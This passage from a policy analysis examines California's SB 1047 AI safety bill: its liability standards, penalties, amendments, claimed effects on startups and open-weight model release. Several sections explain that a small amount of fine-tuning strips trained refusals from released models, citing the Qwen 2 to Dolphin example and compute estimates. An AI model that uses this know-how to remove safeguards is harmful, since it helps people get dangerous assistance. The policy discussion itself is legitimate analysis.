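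Earlier drafts instead required the protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. Opponents often described this as a demand for proof, and Brookings quotes Caltech researchers who called such confidence "virtually impossible". By then the bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Brookings still judged it probably stricter than the standard that replaced it, though less familiar to courts.

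"Reasonable care" describes what a developer does, while "reasonable assurance" describes how confident it can be in the result. A company that ran every known test and still could not tell whether its model was dangerous might have taken reasonable care without being able to give any assurance. But the final text also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and on its face this rule made no exception for careful companies. The change to "reasonable care" would therefore have helped that company only if a court did not treat an unmeasured risk as unreasonable.

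Under the bill, only the attorney general and employees seeking protection from retaliation could have sued a developer. Injured people would have kept their ordinary negligence claims and could have cited a published protocol or audit report as evidence. The bill would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, and it would have let courts hold a company liable even if it had set up subsidiaries to avoid paying.

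### Suits before any harm

The attorney general could bring a civil action over any violation, but what a court could order depended on the circumstances.

The large penalties required actual harm to people or property, or an imminent threat to public safety, but the harm did not have to be a critical harm. A single death caused by a violation could have been enough, and arguably the theft of the model's weights after the developer had neglected security could have been too. A developer could have owed these penalties for less than $500 million in damage, because that figure only helped define the disasters it had to guard against.

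The attorney general could have sought a court order before anyone was hurt or in immediate danger, either to make a developer publish a missing protocol or to stop it from releasing a model it had not tested. Calvin noted that California courts grant an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury, a standard he considered high but not impossible to meet. Anthropic's August letter called the power "a vector for overreach", though narrower than in earlier versions. Because the limit on this power came from judges rather than the bill's text, a cautious company would have had some reason to worry about an ambitious attorney general.

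Brookings wrote that the August amendments significantly weakened the bill by letting the state sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. Brookings overlooked the injunctions and the penalties for smaller harms.

The amendments nearly reversed the earlier arrangement. Under the California Legislature's April draft, a court could impose a penalty for any violation but could issue an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat. If a developer ignored its protocol without causing or threatening harm, a court could have fined it a tenth of its development costs but could not have ordered it to comply. Under the final text, a court could have ordered the developer to comply but could not have imposed that penalty. This was better for a bill meant to prevent disasters, because an injunction can stop a dangerous release, while a fine for a harmless lapse mostly makes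 companies nervous.

### The size of the penalties

A first violation carried a maximum penalty of 10% of the cost, at market prices, of the computing power used to train the model, and any later violation carried a maximum of 30%. For the cheapest covered model, at just over $100 million, the maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. For Grok 3, at the earlier estimate of $490 million, they would have been $49 million and $147 million. The April draft had based the penalty on the whole cost of developing the model apart from labour, which would have been larger and harder to calculate.

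Because penalties were tied to the cost of compute, they would have risen with the developer's investment rather than with the damage. For a violation that led to a $500 million disaster, the developer of the cheapest covered model would have faced at most $10 million in penalties, or 2% of the loss. The maximum would have been the same for a $5 billion disaster. It would also have fallen for a model of a given ability as training became cheaper. The attorney general could also have sought damages, punitive damages for the worst conduct, and a court order keeping a valuable product off the market, which were stronger deterrents.

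Cluster operators would have faced much smaller penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation of the customer checks, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. The state could have imposed these without showing harm.

### What the amendments changed

The table compares the final text with the drafts of February and April 2024.

| Provision | Early draft | Enrolled text | Who asked for the change |
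|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against dangerous capabilities or the harms from them | Reasonable care, judged partly by the quality of the protocol | Anthropic proposed judging care by the protocol; Caltech researchers and other opponents objected to what they saw as a demand for proof |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division; the Government Operations Agency takes over its main tasks, overseen by a board | Anthropic and others worried about a new bureaucracy |
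| False statements | Penalty of perjury | Existing civil liability for false documents filed with the state | Anthropic; the startup investor Y Combinator also objected |
| Large civil penalties | For any violation | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or under an imminent threat; could include deleting the model | For any violation, within the usual limits; no mention of deletion | Anthropic opposed deletion; Calvin explains the rest as closer alignment with existing law |
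| Models judged harmless | Exempt from most duties | No exemption | Assembly privacy committee |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Every year from 2026 | Assembly privacy committee, which proposed 2028 |
| Test plans | Specific tests and passing results, set before training | A procedure before training; specific tests recorded before release | Anthropic |
| Prices | Uniform public price lists for models and computing | Removed | Anthropic, startups and larger companies |

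The new condition on penalties changed the most for developers. It removed the risk of a fine of many millions of dollars for a lapse that hurt nobody. That risk was the clearest way the early drafts might have discouraged lawful work.

Of the changes to the bill, removing perjury had the least effect, despite the attention it received. Brookings explains that perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified, and that prosecutors rarely bring such charges. Y Combinator had nonetheless promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

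Two amendments made the bill stricter. Under the April draft, a developer could claim an exemption from most of the duties if it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, even before training. CalChamber called this a catch-22 because a company could not test a model before training it and could not train it before deciding whether it qualified. The second claim was wrong, since the draft let a developer train without the exemption if it took the required precautions. The committee agreed that it made little sense to judge a model before it existed, but it removed the exemption, so every covered developer had to write a protocol and test its model. The committee also made audits compulsory. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the June hearing, according to the transcript published by CalMatters, a California news organisation.

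The Frontier Model Division had lost most of its power to dictate safety measures before Wiener removed it from the bill, so its removal mattered less than that earlier change. The April draft required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included relevant guidance from the division, and to meet any further criteria it set for their protocols. By July, they only had to consider official guidance.

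In August three of its tasks passed to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute limits, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The rules for auditors would have been binding, and Anthropic thought they might bring back enforcement before harm occurred. Auditors had to check compliance with every safety duty, including the duty to take reasonable care, so the agency's rules on how to check could have influenced what developers did long before a court ruled on it. Anthropic did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement, but it found the wording ambiguous. A developer could have ignored an auditor's advice, but it would have had to publish any finding that it had broken the law, and the attorney general could have taken that finding to court.

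## Would the bill have crushed startups?

Many of the bill's opponents represented companies far smaller than the developers it targeted. In June 2024 Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, sent legislators a letter with more than 140 signatories, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, also campaigned against the bill.

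The opponents' strongest argument was that developers of general-purpose software would face legal risk from uses they could not foresee. "Developers often cannot predict all possible applications of their models," Y Combinator wrote, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. A large company can live with that risk because it already employs lawyers, but a startup has to hire them with money it needs for computing. The startup might therefore build something less ambitious, leave the state or never find an investor. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, predicted that developers would "pull back and act defensively" and that "little tech" would suffer most.

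The argument that the bill would have crushed startups combines several claims. The bill might have regulated startups directly, immediately or as computing became cheaper. Suppliers might have passed the cost of complying on to startups. Vague wording might have frightened founders whom the bill did not cover, and investors might have invested elsewhere.

### Whether startups were covered

The bill's main duties applied to a startup only if it was a "developer" of a covered model. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) gave several reasons to think that many startups would count as developers.

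It wrote that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million, citing as evidence that several had raised more than that from investors. But a startup also spends its investors' money on salaries, data and other models, while the bill counted only the computing for a single model. Still, some startups are very large. xAI, founded in 2023, trained the first model known to have passed the compute limit. Li's own company, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024) and could have afforded a covered model if it had spent most of that on one training run. Wiener's assurance that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups" was therefore too simple, because a startup with rich investors can also be a large lab.

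The firm also argued that anyone who modified a covered model would fall under the law, because the definition of a covered model derivative had no minimum size. The definition did lack a minimum, but in both the version the firm was criticising and the enrolled text, this made the original developer responsible for more copies and did not turn the people who altered them into developers.

A hypothetical startup spends $8 million training a model from scratch. It can perform about 6 × 10^24 operations at $2 per chip-hour with the chips assumed earlier, roughly a seventeenth of the compute limit. The bill would not have required it to give the state a safety protocol, audit or statement of compliance, and its cloud provider would not have had to ask whether it meant to train a covered model. The startup would have been exempt even if its model had matched Grok 3, as DeepSeek-R1 did on a similar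 estimated budget. Only the performance test in the early drafts might have covered such a model.

### Limits that fall over time

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, expected the bill to come to cover small companies as computing became cheaper. In its letter, the firm compared the compute limit to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted supercomputers slower than a modern phone.

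The prediction assumes that 10^26 operations will keep getting cheaper and that nothing else keeps small companies outside the bill's scope. The first assumption was sound, but the second was wrong because of the bill's $100 million limit. The export controls measured only computing speed. If they had also been limited to machines costing many millions of dollars, they would never have come close to covering phones.

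Midha objected that nobody knew which costs to count, and asked about data, researchers' salaries and earlier training runs. The enrolled text settled most of these questions by counting only the cost of computing power. It was still unclear whether failed runs counted, which might have mattered to a company spending $95 million but not to one spending $8 million.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, gave a better example in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, warning that the proposed regulator could change the threshold for fine-tuning and force small teams to hire auditors. The summer draft did allow this because it set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called the regulator's discretion "considerably constrained", because any new threshold had to focus on the models that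 posed the greatest risk, but this was a weaker protection than a fixed dollar amount. In August Wiener added a $10 million minimum that no agency could lower, which answered Ng's objection.

### The claim that founders could go to jail

Y Combinator's most alarming claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". It rested on wording in the drafts that required a senior officer, often a founder at a startup, to sign an annual "certification under penalty of perjury". The industry group Chamber of Progress pointed out in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that perjury in California carries up to four years in prison.

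A founder could have gone to jail in this way only if the company had trained a covered model, the founder had signed a certification that proved wrong, and a court had treated the mistake as perjury. The last condition fails because perjury requires a knowing lie. As Wiener (2024) wrote on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." Under the spring draft, a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it met the other requirements.

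Chamber of Progress imagined a criminal who writes malicious code and uses an AI model only for the accompanying email. It suggested that the model's developer might face a perjury investigation, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang. The comparison leaves out that perjury would have required someone at the developer to knowingly make a false statement to the state, however the criminal used the model.

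Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful argument in August. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, but pointed out that officers would be swearing to matters of judgement, such as how large a harm might be. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would cost money and make the certifications less informative. That is plausible, and an honest founder could have good reason to pay for such advice even if the risk of prison was small.

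Wiener removed the perjury clause that month. Developers would still have had an incentive to list every danger, though a weaker one, because civil penalties for false documents still applied.

Like the opponents' letters, Wiener's July letter would have misled founders about the bill. He told startups that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but the draft at that time allowed civil penalties for any violation.

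### Fear of a vague law

Ng thought the bill's ambiguity would "paralyze many teams". A developer might take precautions that seemed sensible at the time, only for a jury to decide years later that they had been unreasonable. This would hold back a small startup only if its founders were unsure whether the law applied to them or wrongly believed that it did.

The bill's text gave startups little reason to fear being crushed. Its vaguest terms, such as "reasonable care" and "materially enabled", mattered only to developers above the compute and cost thresholds, which were among its clearest provisions. Y Combinator warned that the bill defined artificial intelligence so broadly that courts could apply it to "even pedestrian software". Wiener correctly replied that ordinary software would not meet the thresholds, which limited the effect of the broad definition.

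Few founders read bills, and some who had been told they could go to jail might still have cancelled lawful projects. This harm would have come from inaccurate warnings as much as from the bill, and for exempt companies it would probably have faded once they saw that the state required nothing of them. Companies above the limits would have had a more lasting problem, because they could have learned only from court cases how much care was enough.

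### Costs passed down by suppliers

Most AI startups do not train large models. PitchBook, which tracks private investment, found that founders can now build on existing models instead of training their own, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). The bill would have affected these startups mainly through its effect on the developers whose models they use.

A second hypothetical startup sells software for processing insurance claims and pays a supplier $600,000 a year to use a covered model. Its product would have contained a covered model derivative, because the bill's definition included a copy of a covered model combined with other software. But the startup would not have been a developer. The enrolled text from the California Legislature would also have voided any terms of service that shifted the supplier's liability under the bill to the startup.

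The supplier could still have raised its prices. If compliance cost it $20 million a year on sales of $2 billion, passing on the full amount would have raised prices by 1%, and the startup would have paid another $6,000 a year. Competition from models below the limits might have kept the increase smaller.

The most serious argument about suppliers was that a startup could lose access to its model altogether. Andreessen Horowitz warned that businesses could suddenly lose access if the attorney general obtained an order to shut a model down. The final text no longer named shutdown as a remedy, but it still allowed injunctions. A developer might also have shut a model down itself. It would have had to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill did not mention the effect on ordinary customers. A startup built around one model could have lost its product for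 weeks. A court-ordered shutdown would have been unlikely because California courts set a high bar for injunctions, and a startup could have protected itself by making its product work with a second supplier's model.

### Investors and companies that grow

Investors back a small company because it might become very large. A duty that begins at $100 million can therefore lower the company's value today if investors expect the company to reach that size and the duty is expensive enough to matter. The NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital industry's trade association, said the bill could "stifle innovation" and "harm California's economy".

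A third hypothetical company spends $90 million on computing for a model in 2026 and plans to spend $150 million on the next one in 2027. At $2 per chip-hour, the first model uses about 6.5 × 10^25 operations and is exempt. The second uses about 1.08 × 10^26 and is covered, assuming the agency has not changed the compute limit. The company would have to meet all of the bill's requirements for the second model, from the safety protocol to the yearly audit.

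Nobody can say with confidence what this would have cost. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls estimates of compliance costs for AI rules "notoriously unreliable". In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) used four language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a different and much broader California bill on automated decisions, and got $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. Few companies could have met SB 1047's duties that cheaply. But even at ten times the higher figure, or $6 million a year, the cost would have equalled 4% of the third company's 2027 training budget. For the company with the $8 million model, it would have been 75%, which is why the exemption mattered.

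The 4% could be too low, because protecting a model against well-funded attackers is expensive, although a company with a $150 million model has its own reasons to do it. The company could also have avoided all of these duties by using about 8% less computing power to train its model, since at $2 per chip-hour a training run passes the threshold of 10^26 operations at about $139 million. Some companies would probably have done so, which would have been a small loss of the kind critics feared but would also have rewarded more efficient training.

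Y Combinator thought companies would leave California, because those outside the state would be free of the burden. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. But its definition of a developer didn't mention where a company was based or whether it did business in California, so a company that moved to Texas and kept its Californian customers could not have counted on escaping the bill. Andreessen Horowitz believed the US Constitution would limit the state's reach, but no court ever ruled on the question.

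Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that companies might instead "simply not release models in California". She noted that Meta had recently withheld an advanced model from Europe. A global company can give up one market more easily than a startup can give up its home state, so startups were mostly at risk as customers, who could lose access to larger companies' models.

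### Whether the bill would have protected large companies

Some of the same critics also argued that a rule written for large developers would help those developers. Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" because big companies could send lawyers and lobbyists to shape the definitions while small ones could not. Ng thought the proposed five-member board would be an easy target for lobbying.

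Supporters replied that small companies were exempt, which is a strong answer for the first two startups. A rule protects established companies when it raises their competitors' costs more than their own, and SB 1047 would have raised costs for the largest developers but not for a company with an $8 million model. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024) reported that Google and Meta opposed the bill. Their opposition is some evidence that they did not expect it to protect them from competition, though a company can dislike a rule and still gain from its effect on rivals.

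Lobbying the board would have had limits too. By August the bill gave the board nine seats, one reserved for the open-source community and one for the AI industry. Even a successful lobbyist could not have made the agency lower the dollar limits.

The argument is stronger for the third company. An annual cost of $6 million is 4% of a $150 million training budget but only 0.3% of a $2 billion one, so the bill would have favoured the largest developers over those just below them. The reasonable care test could have added to this advantage, because courts would have compared a developer's protocol with others, many of them written by the richest laboratories. A newcomer with a similar model but a much smaller staff might have looked careless by comparison. This comparison was only one factor, but over time it could have made the leading companies' practices the de facto standard.

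The early rule on uniform prices, which Wiener dropped in August, also prohibited anticompetitive discrimination in price or access. This might have helped some startups by stopping a large supplier from favouring others, although startups were among those that objected to the rule.

### Investment since SB 53

SB 1047 never took effect, but SB 53 has applied since January 2026. If having a frontier AI law were enough to drive startups out of California, some sign of that should have appeared by now.

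California started from a strong position. In its August 2024 letter, the NVCA counted more than 850 Californian AI startups, which had raised $31 billion so far that year. In 2025, companies based in the state took a record 80% of the AI funding tracked by Crunchbase, a database of startups, according to an article republished by CryptoRank. That is evidently a share of the funding for American companies, since these received only 79% of the world total according to TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with $163 billion in 2025* (2026). The record came after the veto, but Newsom signed SB 53 that same year.

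Investment has grown since the law took effect. Axios (2026) reported that American companies raised $412.7 billion in venture capital in the first half of 2026, 29% more than in all of 2025. AI companies received 86% of it. The law firm Foley & Lardner found in *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* that California had benefited more than other states. But deals of $100 million or more made up over 81% of the national total, so these figures are weak evidence about small startups.

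Pre-seed funding, the first outside money a company raises, is a better measure. Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted*, which draws on startups that use Carta's software to track who owns their shares, put California's total at $1.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. California's share of the national total rose more than any other state's, to roughly 53% (calculated from Carta's figures). Funding grew by 64% in the Bay Area, where the AI industry is concentrated, and appears to have declined in the rest of California. A law that frightened AI founders should have lowered California's share and reduced funding most in the Bay Area.

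New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which covers almost the same developers as California's SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Yet New York's share of pre-seed funding fell more than any other state's. Since the two states had similar laws but opposite results, something other than the laws probably drove the funding, most likely the Bay Area's existing lead in AI.

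Not all small companies have done well. Neville (2026) reported in *The venture market shifted in the first half of the year*, using Carta's early data, that seed funding, usually the next stage after pre-seed, fell by nearly half across the country in the first half of 2026, while later rounds grew. The fall was national, so it is weak evidence against a Californian law. The boom is equally weak evidence for the law, since investors might have put even more into California without it.

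SB 53 is also much milder than SB 1047, so its record is only indirect evidence about the earlier bill. The law firm ZwillGen lists provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out, including safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, the ability to shut models down and penalties based on computing costs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that SB 53 also places no duties on cloud providers. The investment figures are evidence against the claim that merely having a frontier AI law would scare investors away, but they can't show how investors would have reacted to SB 1047's higher costs, particularly for the third company. SB 1047 would have applied in full to that company's 2027 model, while SB 53's strictest duties would apply only if the company's annual revenue exceeded $500 million.

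## Would the bill have ended open release of models?

Startups that build on other companies' models had more to lose from the disappearance of free models than from any duty the bill placed on them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported in 2024 that opponents' greatest fear was that companies like Meta would stop publishing their models to limit their liability, leaving firms that couldn't afford to train a model from scratch with nothing to build on. Meta made Llama, then the leading American family of open-weight models. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* counted over a million downloads of Llama 3 and more than 600 modified versions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Meta and IBM backed the Alliance, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, but nobody disputed that many small companies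 relied on Llama.

### Why open models were the hardest case

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer apply its filters or close suspicious accounts when others run the model. The only safeguards left are the refusals trained into the model, which anyone with modest skill can train away.

Jeremy Howard is an AI researcher who helped invent the way developers now fine-tune language models. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) compared Alibaba's Qwen 2 with Dolphin, a version that other people had fine-tuned. Asked about detention camps in Xinjiang, Qwen 2 called them "a complete lie". Dolphin answered that China had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. The fine-tuning took about 0.03% as long as the original training. Most readers outside China will welcome that change, but the same method can make a model stop refusing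 to help with a weapon.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reached a similar conclusion from figures for GPT-4. OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many.

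### What a developer had to be able to shut down

Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown." The bill's final text defined this as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or covered model derivative that the developer controlled. The definition did not include copies on other people's computers that the developer did not control.

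Earlier drafts were much less clear. In the text that reached the Assembly committee in June, the shutdown duty covered all copies on machines in the possession of the developer or a computing cluster's operator. The text exempted models under licences that the parties had not negotiated individually, an indirect way of describing open release. The AI Alliance understood the duty as requiring a switch that would halt a model and everything derived from it, and asked how this could work after someone had downloaded the weights.

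The committee rewrote the definition and assured open-source developers that their downloads would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Its wording still listed "a covered model" without specifying who controlled it, but the final text did specify this. Representative Zoe Lofgren nevertheless warned in an August letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, that developers would have to add kill switches to their AI systems. Under the final text, Meta would have needed to be able to turn off only the copies of Llama on its own servers.

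Cloud providers could still have shut down an open model running on rented machines. The bill would have required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down the computing resources of any customer who used enough of them to train a covered model, including resources running a downloaded copy of such a model. Neither the developer nor a cloud provider could have shut down a copy that someone ran on their own hardware.

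The problem of recalling released models has since come up under another California law, the AI Transparency Act. In June 2026 GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in seeking changes to the act. They objected to its provisions on revoking licences, because open-source licences are meant to be permanent. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, published a template letter accusing the companies of deliberately misunderstanding those licences. Revoking a licence makes further use unlawful but does not delete existing copies. Any shutdown duty that California adopts after the hacking incidents of 2026 will also fail to delete copies that others have already downloaded.

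### Who answered for a modified model

The original developer would have remained responsible for modified copies until someone else changed the model enough for it to count as a new one under the bill. The final text set that threshold at fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Whoever did so would have become the developer of a covered model, with all the duties that entailed.

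At 2024 prices the compute condition was much the harder to meet. With the chip assumed earlier, which sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

3 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 21 million chip-hours ≈ $42 million

$10 million ÷ $2 = 5 million chip-hours ≈ 7.2 × 10^24 operations

Anyone who reached the compute limit had therefore already spent about four times the $10 million limit. A cruder estimate also puts the cost above $10 million. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* put the price of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in July 2024, so 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million.

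The $10 million condition would have begun to matter only when a chip-hour of this kind cost less than about 48 cents. If a dollar kept buying 1.8 times as much training each year, the price would have fallen that far in about two and a half years. The condition mattered mainly as protection in case a regulator lowered the compute limit, as Ng had feared.

An earlier draft shifted responsibility from the original developer to the fine-tuner once fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original model's training compute. The fixed limit was slightly higher than this for the smallest covered models, but lower for any model trained with more than 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For a model the size of Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, the original developer would have remained responsible under the 25% rule until someone spent about $174 million on fine-tuning.

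The limit in both versions was far above the amount of fine-tuning needed to change a model's behaviour. If Howard's 0.03% is a fair guide, transforming the smallest covered model would take about 3 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the limit, and cost around $42,000. The original developer would therefore have been responsible for almost every modification anyone was likely to make. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much fine-tuning by others, writing that "it is not clear that this is possible."

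The August amendments also introduced an apparent drafting mistake. They added the $10 million figure to the definition of a covered model derivative, so that, on a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy counted only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. The $42,000 modification would then have produced neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The legislature is unlikely to have meant to exempt the cheapest and most common way to remove safeguards. Even so, the exemption might not have helped the developer much, since the state could have argued that the original model had "materially enabled" whatever the altered copy did.

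### Whether a capable open model could ever be released

Under the amendments, developers did not have to control copies they had given away, but they still had to consider those copies before release. The bill banned releasing a model if it or any of its derivatives, including those the developer did not control, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer's tests also had to account for the possibility that safeguards would be removed.

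Critics could make a serious argument that the bill would eventually have ended open release of the best models. It required developers to take reasonable care about foreseeable modifications, and it is foreseeable that someone will strip the refusals from a popular open model. Since the developer can't prevent this after release, it would have to judge the model as if the refusals did not exist. If the model without them could give real help to someone planning a mass killing, the risk would be unreasonable and the developer could not release the model openly. As models improved, the best ones would all reach that point, and only closed versions would be lawful.

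Howard went further, arguing that because people can adapt a general-purpose model to anything, requiring developers to show that it is safe means that such models "can't be released at all". This overstates what the bill required. A developer had to show only that it had taken reasonable care and that no unreasonable risk of a critical harm remained, not that the model was harmless for every purpose. A model too weak to help much with a biological weapon would have passed, even if people could easily alter it.

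The more careful argument depends on whether any precaution can survive fine-tuning. Trained refusals generally do not. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute reported better results from removing dangerous biology from the training data. Their models resisted extensive attempts to train the knowledge back in. This precaution is promising, but the models were small and could still use dangerous information that a user supplied.

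A developer can also test how dangerous an attacker could make a model. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The fine-tuned version still fell short of the level that OpenAI classed as high risk, and OpenAI released the original. The model was far below SB 1047's limits, but the exercise is close to what the bill would have required for a larger one. A developer can therefore test for foreseeable modification and still release a model openly, at least while the results are reassuring.

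If the answer were not reassuring, the bill probably would have blocked release, and some supporters thought it should. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI. The newsletter accepted this logic for threats to human survival but found it much less convincing for ordinary dangers. It compared a model to a truck, which someone can fill with fertiliser and diesel fuel to make a bomb. A model that helped with one $500 million cyberattack might also help security teams prevent many others.

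It is unclear whether a developer could have used the benefits of open release as a defense in court. Courts deciding negligence cases often weigh an activity's usefulness against its risk, and the bill's use of "reasonable" and "unreasonable" suggested that they could do so here. But the bill's list of factors covered only the quality of the developer's precautions, not the benefits of release. A cautious lawyer at Meta might well have advised against relying on this defense for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

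### Comparing a model with what people already have

Defenders of open release say that a new model should be judged by how much it adds to what an attacker could do without it. Academic researchers, including Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, call this marginal risk. In 2024 they found that most studies of the dangers of open models had not measured it. Lofgren cited their work in her letter, along with a July 2024 federal report that found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor them instead.

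SB 1047 partly adopted this test by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from "sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative". A developer therefore could not have used the exclusion by showing that a rival had already published an equally dangerous covered model.

The bill's exclusion for publicly accessible information would arguably have covered anything that an exempt model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, output for an ordinary user. Covered developers would therefore have been free to publish more as cheap models improved. The exclusion applied only to information, though, and would not have protected the developer of a model that carried out a cyberattack by itself.

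### Regulating uses instead

Many opponents wanted the state to regulate how people use models rather than the publication of weights. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that making developers liable for other people's misuse would end the distribution of open models. The AI Alliance also recommended regulating high-risk applications. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, used the examples of a web browser and a calculator to make the same argument that Ball had made using the example of a laptop.

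Howard's later essay gave this position a technical basis. It distinguished releasing a model (handing over its weights and code) from deploying one (running it in a system that affects the world). Weights are lists of numbers and do nothing until someone runs them, so Howard proposed that the law cover only deployment, including a company's private use of its own models. Companies such as OpenAI and Google would still have had duties under this proposal, because they deploy what they build, but anyone who only published weights would have had none.

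This division is sensible for most uses of AI. A hospital that installs an open model can test the whole system and keep a doctor in charge, which the model's developer cannot do. The division works badly for the catastrophes SB 1047 addressed, because there the person deploying the model is the attacker, who will not file a safety assessment. Howard conceded that other developers could remove a system's safeguards and that such a rule "can't actually control what people do". Publication is the last point at which a law-abiding company can prevent the harm, which is a good reason to regulate publication if the danger is large enough.

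Howard also doubted that the June text covered base models, which have had their main training but no fine-tuning. The text defined an AI model as a system whose outputs can influence its surroundings, whereas a base model only predicts missing words. If base models were excluded, the bill missed nearly all large models, but if they were included, it blocked their open release. The final text applied this definition to "artificial intelligence" instead and left "artificial intelligence model" undefined. A developer could still have argued that base models were not covered, but a court would have been reluctant to decide that a law about very large models covered almost none of them.

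### The complaints that amendments answered

In a June 2024 letter, Meta objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also complained that no agreed benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required. Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open sourcing. Meta was right about the tests, and the final text eased the problem by requiring a procedure that took reasonable care instead of tests that gave "reasonable assurance".

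Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) had asked for changes of this kind on 8 August. They wrote that developers could not responsibly certify in advance which test results would be sufficient, especially for derivatives. A week later, Wiener announced the amendments that introduced the reasonable care standard. The three organisations also wanted the definition of an open-source model broadened to include models released with legal restrictions on their use. The final text contained no such definition, so it gave all developers of open-weight models the same duties as developers of closed models.

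Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still opposed the bill, arguing that it would concentrate AI in a few large companies and make it "less safe". The safety argument for openness is that outsiders can examine the weights, find flaws and study how a model works. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* likewise credited open models with an essential role in safety research.

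This benefit is real, but the comparison that supporters of openness often make with open-source software holds only in part. Owners of a web server install the repair when researchers find a flaw, because they want to be safe. If researchers find that an open model gives good advice on nerve agents, its developer can publish a safer version, but someone who wants that advice will keep the old one.

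Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by the Chamber of Progress, said that open-source developers would assume "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". It was fair to call the liability indefinite, since a developer can't withdraw a published model and the bill set no cutoff date for modified copies. But "any" was too broad, because the state would have had to show that the developer had violated one of its duties, which concerned only critical harms.

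### Open-weight models since the veto

The week Wiener introduced the bill, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". That was wrong even about the first draft, which did not cover models well below the frontier. The R Street letter argued more carefully that the bill would ban no existing model but would gradually phase out open-source AI "near today's frontier".

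The $100 million limit later made that prediction wrong as well. Llama 3.1-405B, the strongest open-weight model of mid-2024, used less than half of the compute limit. The far more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro would also have been exempt. Companies could have kept publishing models far better than anything available in 2024 without filing any documents with California. Understanding AI had suggested that the dollar limit might make the bill "toothless" if developers learned to train good models cheaply, but said a split between strong closed models and much weaker open ones was more likely.

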